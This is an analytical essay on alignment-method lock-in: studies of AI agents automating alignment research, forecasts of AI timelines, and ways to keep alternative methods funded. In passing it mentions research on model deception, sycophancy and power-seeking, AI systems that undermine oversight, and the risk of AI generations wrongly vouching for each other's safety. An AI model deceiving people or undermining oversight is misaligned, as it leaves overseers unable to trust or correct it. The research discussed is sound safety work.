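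Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which it had not been designed for. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production software, they found no clear improvement.

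Unless people told them to explore widely, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They made faster progress and reached a higher score when each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Testing on small models introduced another bias, because ideas that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on them. Wen and colleagues think those ideas might work on more capable models.

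Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company chose the problem it studied because that problem has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

Chen and colleagues' study, which followed in August, covered ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single AI chip. For every problem, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents outperformed the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

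The agents proposed 1,601 methods, but most of those for any given problem were of the same kind. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% trained it on preferences, mostly with DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the dominant literature. Reinforcement learning was rare because it exceeded the computing limit. The rules also required every method to train the model and return its new weights, which excluded outside controls and formal proofs.

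On two of the ten problems, however, the agents began with fine-tuning on examples and switched to preference training about halfway through, once it scored better. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could use a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. In later audits, the resulting method did much better than the usual one on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. It is therefore easy to make agents try unusual methods, but doing so does not always improve the results.

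Another test shows what can happen when agents search too narrowly. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted some groups of agents to particular kinds of training:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap to a perfect score that their best method closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples, with almost any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
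| Any training method | 26.4% |

The group in the first row proposed the most methods and still came last. Trying more variations did not make up for the missing technique, though this was one run of each kind on one small model.

In the test closest to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 aligned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. To keep the work fast and cheap, the researchers let Sonnet create training data but not propose new training methods, so it could only improve the method it was given.

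Agents seem to need more help deciding what to measure than improving a score. Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human researcher's idea did not help their agents, whereas *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in devising new benchmarks. If no benchmark measures a failure, automated researchers have no score to improve. A method whose main advantage is preventing rare or unforeseen failures would therefore gain least from this kind of research.

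### How a good idea can lose because of its code

An automated researcher usually writes a program for each of several ideas and continues with the idea whose program scores best. The score depends on the program as well as the idea, and Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the program's effect in *The Implementation Lottery*.

The researchers used 31 ordinary machine-learning tasks in which a program sorts the rows of a table into categories. For each task, they wrote four ideas for improving a standard program, such as removing uninformative columns, and left many details open. AI agents then made 3,048 separate attempts to turn these ideas into code. In the largest experiment, on 18 tasks, agents wrote five programs for each idea. The researchers picked the idea whose programs had the best average score, then picked the highest-scoring of those programs. They compared it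 with twelve new programs for the same idea, using data they had not used to make these choices.

Programs that followed the same idea faithfully typically differed by about one percentage point of accuracy. The chosen programs did better than new ones:

| Average gain over the standard program, in percentage points | Agents with a tight limit on steps | Agents with more freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
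| New programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Much of the apparent gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea. The differences are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.08 to 0.82 and 0.05 to 1.12, and they come mostly from a few tasks. On the median task, the difference was only about 0.03 points for one kind of agent and 0.02 for the other.

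An unlucky program can make a good idea look bad in the same way. Suppose programs for idea B score 0.5 points higher on average than programs for idea A, and the scores for each idea follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an agent writes one program for each idea, A will score higher about 36% of the time, and the agent will drop the better idea. If it writes five programs for each and compares their averages, this falls to about 21%.

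AI agents may be especially likely to wrongly reject unfamiliar methods, because they have many working examples of RLHF to learn from but hardly any of Scientist AI. If 60% of an agent's programs for an unfamiliar method contained a serious mistake, a single attempt would usually fail even if the method were good, but five independent attempts would all fail for this reason only about 8% of the time.

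Ning and colleagues did not find that this happens often. In their main tests, judging ideas by the average of several programs had no clear advantage over judging them by one. They did not study alignment, where the differences between methods may be larger or smaller. Wen and colleagues point out that a search based only on scores might abandon a whole direction after one unstable training run, whereas an agent that reads the training records could find the fault and try again.

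### Mabrok's argument and its limits

Mabrok compares the progress of science to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly making whichever small change reduces the error fastest. In this analogy, scientists replace their present framework f with a slightly better one:

new f = f − η × (slope of C at f)

C is the cost of a framework, as before, and η is how quickly scientists absorb changes. Reviewers, teachers and funders reward work that starts from the current framework, so the field can end up in a local optimum. Mabrok thinks scientific revolutions are too rare and keep too much of what came before. Quantum mechanics, for instance, gave up determinism but kept differential equations.

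AI could make this worse. Most AI research tools speed up work within existing frameworks, which makes those frameworks more productive and raises the cost of leaving them. AI systems also learn from the literature that the existing frameworks produced, so they may only recombine its ideas. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox, and gives five reasons why it need not be fatal:

- The literature includes abandoned ideas, which an AI system could match to current problems.
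- It also records failures and anomalies, which show where the current framework breaks down.
- An AI system has no career to protect, no funder to please and no years of training in one approach.
- It can manipulate formal structures without the habits of thought that make some of them seem unnatural to people.
- It could work out how a science might have developed from different starting assumptions.

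Chen and colleagues' results partly contradict the third reason, because their agents had no careers or funders but still concentrated on the methods that dominate the literature. The agents did switch when another method scored better, which supports Mabrok, but they only switched from one kind of training to another. The first reason looks more promising for alignment, because an agent could search old papers for neglected proposals and write a working prototype of each.

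Research resembles gradient descent in that small changes to a method reveal little about very different methods, but the comparison is otherwise loose. A gradient exists only where arbitrarily small changes are possible. A developer can slightly lower β, the penalty for drift in RLHF, but no series of tiny steps leads from a reward model to a mathematical proof. Gradient descent also moves a single point, whereas scientists work on many methods at once, so ten people can work on Scientist AI while hundreds work on RLHF.

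Mabrok's formula treats a slope near zero as a sign that a field is trapped, but the slope is also zero at a mountain pass, where some directions lead up and others down. If each of 20 directions were equally and independently likely to lead up or down, only about one flat point in a million would be a true local minimum, where every direction leads up. Real directions are not independent, but researchers in a field that has stopped improving may still not have tried the right small change.

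The formula also treats C, the cost of a framework, as fixed, but Mabrok's warning about AI holds only if that cost falls as people work on the framework. Arthur's model of increasing returns includes this effect, so it better explains how AI could entrench a method. Outside developments can also lower the cost, as GPUs did for neural networks.

### How many choices are left

If AI systems take over research soon, people may have little time to develop and choose another alignment method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, mostly on software tasks. If horizons keep growing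 at that rate, about tenfold a year, they would reach about seven working weeks by late 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster among them who was most optimistic about AI progress gave only even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

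The change follows METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

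Suppose a company reconsiders its alignment method every six months, when it trains a new model. People would have about two of these decisions left if they hand alignment research over to AI systems at the end of 2027, and about twelve if they wait until the end of 2032. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products only in 2027, so with the earlier handover, companies might have to decide about Scientist AI before anyone had tested it properly.

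Faster research also means more experiments, and so more chances to switch. Arthur's second example shows how the two effects compete. Method B starts badly but improves quickly, and its total payoff overtakes A's only after 61 uses. If a laboratory can normally run 20 trials a year, and each trial teaches it as much as one adoption does in the example, the better choice is:

| Time before the hand-over | Speed of research | Number of trials | Method with the higher total payoff |
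|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | Normal | 120 | B |
| One year | Twice normal | 40 | A |
| One year | Ten times normal | 200 | B |

With one year left, B is worth starting only if research runs a little over three times as fast as normal. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is lower than this, but the example's numbers are invented and the speed-up may keep growing.

Research on unfamiliar alignment methods may not speed up as much as AI research in general. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a shortage of computing power has not held back research so far but could later. A shortage would matter most for methods that need their own pretraining. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more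 slowly than capabilities because some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days.

After people hand alignment research over to AI systems, those systems could still switch methods, and they could probably rewrite the software and retrain the models faster than people can. But they would need to recognise that another method was better, and their judgment would depend partly on how developers had trained them.

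*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that the plan could produce convincing but wrong conclusions even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so ten papers in favour of a method may all rest on one faulty assumption. Reviewers who count them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident in the method.

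Bowkis and colleagues also say that people are bad at checking decisions about how to divide resources between research directions. In the later stages of the plan, people would still make these decisions, much as a funding body does. They could still back a different alignment method, but most of their evidence about it would come from agents that developers had aligned using the existing method.

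## Ways to keep alternatives available

People may get to choose an alignment method only a few more times before AI systems take over the research. Economists who study lock-in would advise them to support rival methods before one gets a decisive lead, and to put off committing while nobody knows which is best. Adapters, which let people change one part of a system and keep the rest, can also make a later switch easier.

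### Lessons from lock-in theory

Arthur thought a government with a clear favourite should "tilt" the process towards it at the outset, and warned that small subsidies will not bring back a technology that has already lost. In the second example in Arthur's model, getting method B started costs 63 if nobody has yet adopted A. After 100 people have chosen A, the first adopter of B needs a payment of 16, and the same 63 runs out after four adopters, so the fifth chooses A.

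This warning is about paying people to adopt a method. A funder who only wants to find out whether a method works can pay for a prototype without persuading anybody to switch, so a small research grant can be useful even after lock-in. If the prototype succeeds, somebody still has to pay for the switch. Arthur was also cautious about funding exploration. A technology's eventual returns may be hard to establish, as in the dispute over solar energy subsidies, and exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs, as does staying on an inferior one.

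David thinks the policy lessons of path dependence are subtler than critics presume, and that governments should often keep options open while they learn more. A laboratory can do this cheaply by keeping copies of a model from before its alignment training. Saved versions of o3 made the experiment on graders possible, and researchers could try a completely different method on copies like these.

The payment checker and LawZero's planned guardrail are both adapters, because they work with whatever model a company already uses. But adapters also make it easier to keep using the current alignment method, because a company has less reason to change how its model is trained if a guardrail catches most of the model's mistakes.

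### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a company's established method is worth 10 each time the company aligns a new model with it. An untried method has a 10% chance of being worth 30 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. Adopting it blind would bring in 3 on average, so the company should stay with what it knows. But for 12 it could run a test that shows whether the new method works. If it does, every later model gains 20:

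value of the test = 0.1 × 20 × number of later models − 12

| Situation | Later models that benefit | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| People hand over research at the end of 2027 | 2 | −8 |
| Break-even | 6 | 0 |
| People hand over research at the end of 2032 | 12 | +12 |
| Hand-over at the end of 2027, and AI systems keep the method for 50 more models | 52 | +92 |

Short timelines are a reason to test alternatives to the established alignment method if AI systems will keep whatever method they inherit, because people's last choice will then affect every later model. If the test results would soon stop mattering, short timelines are instead a reason to stay with the established method. Which case applies depends on how well AI systems would reconsider the method themselves.

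The test also has to finish in time, since a three-year test is useless to a company with one year left. If the test detected only half of the working methods, the company would need 12 later models to break even instead of six.

A test that no single company would pay for can be worthwhile if several companies share the result. If four companies each expect to train two more models, the test is worth −8 to any one of them alone but +4 to all of them together, because the result applies to eight models. Public funders can count the benefit to all four companies.

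### AE Studio's neglected approaches

The software consultancy AE Studio looks for plausible alignment ideas that few others are pursuing, because it suspects that the leading research agendas have reached local optima. Its first list of ten such ideas included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain signals as a reward, scaling up provably safe designs and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. The company initially put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, partly in the hope of making people capable enough to solve alignment, but turned to alignment directly when it came to expect advanced AI sooner.

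A simple probability model supports this strategy. If each of n neglected approaches has a chance p of being crucial, and the chances are independent, then

chance that at least one is crucial = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, 100 approaches give a 63% chance and 1,000 give more than 99%.

AE Studio acknowledges that it assumed independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the approaches can work, perhaps because they all misjudge what advanced AI will be like, and that otherwise each has a 2% chance. Each approach still has a 1% chance overall, but 100 approaches give only a 43% chance that at least one works, and adding more can never raise it above 50%. A funder should therefore look for ideas that rest on different assumptions, rather than simply for more ideas.

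Self-other overlap, one of the programme's early results, was inspired by evidence linking a similar overlap in the human brain to prosocial behaviour. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), researchers ran a language model on pairs of matching sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, then trained it to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two. Fine-tuning three models, with five random seeds, took about 65 minutes. AE Studio had found in an earlier experiment that this kind of training reduced deceptive behaviour in a simple simulated environment.

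Too much overlap could leave a model unable to tell itself apart from other people. Vaiana, one of the researchers, describes a check for this in which the model sees a valuable object in one room while a character called Bob sees it in another.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a later project with Anthropic. Each layer of the network has a large core and several smaller modules, and labels on the training data determine which of these are updated during training. Knowledge of virology, for example, then collects in a module that the company can switch off. Anthropic explains that a company that filtered its training data instead would have to train two models to offer one version to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another to everyone else. GRAM worked on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but Anthropic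 has not applied it to its production models.

GRAM restricts misuse, so it resembles Moonshot's removal of hacking data more than it resembles an alternative to RLHF. Self-other overlap is closer to an alternative, but it is still a fine-tuning method. The programme has therefore added variety within training-based alignment but has not produced a replacement for training. It has also shown that a leading laboratory will work on an idea with outsiders.

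This may partly reflect what the programme looks for. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates the programme's staff at about 15 full-time equivalents and describes its search for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Companies would readily adopt such methods, but the same criterion would count against Scientist AI, which has a high alignment tax.

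### Public money, shared priorities and open tests

Public funders can support methods that have no customers yet. Britain's ARIA has paid for research on both guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI, though the Scientist AI work has so far produced mainly theory. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA has funded AICRAFT, a programme that invited alignment researchers to apply. Governments can also be customers. According to AE Studio, the Pentagon's digital and AI office has judged GRAM eligible for purchase.

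International panels have less direct influence. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute hopes will inform research funding. Its main updates respond to the past year's developments, such as growing misuse, powerful models with public weights and systems that undermine oversight. But it describes problems to solve and does not choose between methods, so its effect on any one alternative method is hard to trace.

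An evaluation open to any alignment method would let researchers show that an alternative works. In its study of automated researchers, Anthropic scored ideas from AI agents and from experienced people in the same way. It also checked that models kept their capabilities, and that the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

An unknown researcher could do well on such a test, but the rules for the agents required new model weights, which excluded controls that operate outside the model, such as guardrails. If entrants could submit a complete working system instead, the test could compare a guardrail with a fine-tuned model. This change would not help researchers whose method has not been implemented.

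### How much time one company's pause buys

Slowing AI development would give people more time to develop every alternative. In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capabilities development so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

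The training delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

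Amodei called the six weeks Anthropic loses by pausing "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Everyone else gains much less time from the pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which the project thinks is slightly too low.

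Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining pause | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
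| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The waiting periods have a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All three estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling, so they do not confirm each other.

A laboratory that can run 20 trials of a new alignment method in a year, as in the earlier example, needs about 18 days for each. An extra 126 days would allow almost seven more trials, but two or three would not allow even one. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)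 still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Competition makes it difficult for one company to do much more alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down on its own. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier.

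The pause may matter more inside Anthropic. Until pretraining starts, the company can still change what the model learns at that stage, including any text meant to improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) also reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is at least ten times as many people as Arb Research counted working on Scientist AI. But many of them are experts in training models, so they will probably strengthen Anthropic's current methods unless the company assigns some of them to other methods.

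### Objections to supporting more methods

Good alignment researchers are scarce, and supporting many methods could spread them too thinly. Suppose there are 100 researchers and 100 independent ideas, and each idea has a 1% chance of success if five people work on it but no chance with fewer. With one researcher per idea, every idea fails. Splitting the researchers into 20 teams of five, each working on a different idea, gives about an 18% chance that at least one succeeds.

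This is a good reason to fund in stages. A few people, helped by AI agents, can run a quick trial of an idea, and larger teams can then work on the ideas that do well. It is a weaker reason to support no alternatives, because moving five people from a method with 500 reduces its staff by 1% but could double the staff of a small rival.

Another worry is that funders will support weak ideas for the sake of variety. If 100 ideas each have a 1% chance of being good, about one will be. A test that wrongly passes 5% of bad ideas will pass about five of them along with the good one. A second, independent test would remove nearly all of these, so funders need to budget for repeated tests and be willing to stop funding ideas that fail. They should also favour methods that are likely to fail in different cases than RLHF does.

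The objection about current users is harder to answer. Existing methods already protect millions of people, and the Singapore Consensus finds that they could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If an engineer stops working on jailbreaks to develop a mathematical theory of safety, users may be worse off for years, with no later benefit if the theory fails.

But the Singapore Consensus attributes the gap to weak incentives and accountability, which a few more engineers would not fix. New alignment work also doesn't have to take people from existing safety teams. Anthropic took its 100 employees from the teams that make its models more capable, and a company could staff a small project on a rival method the same way.
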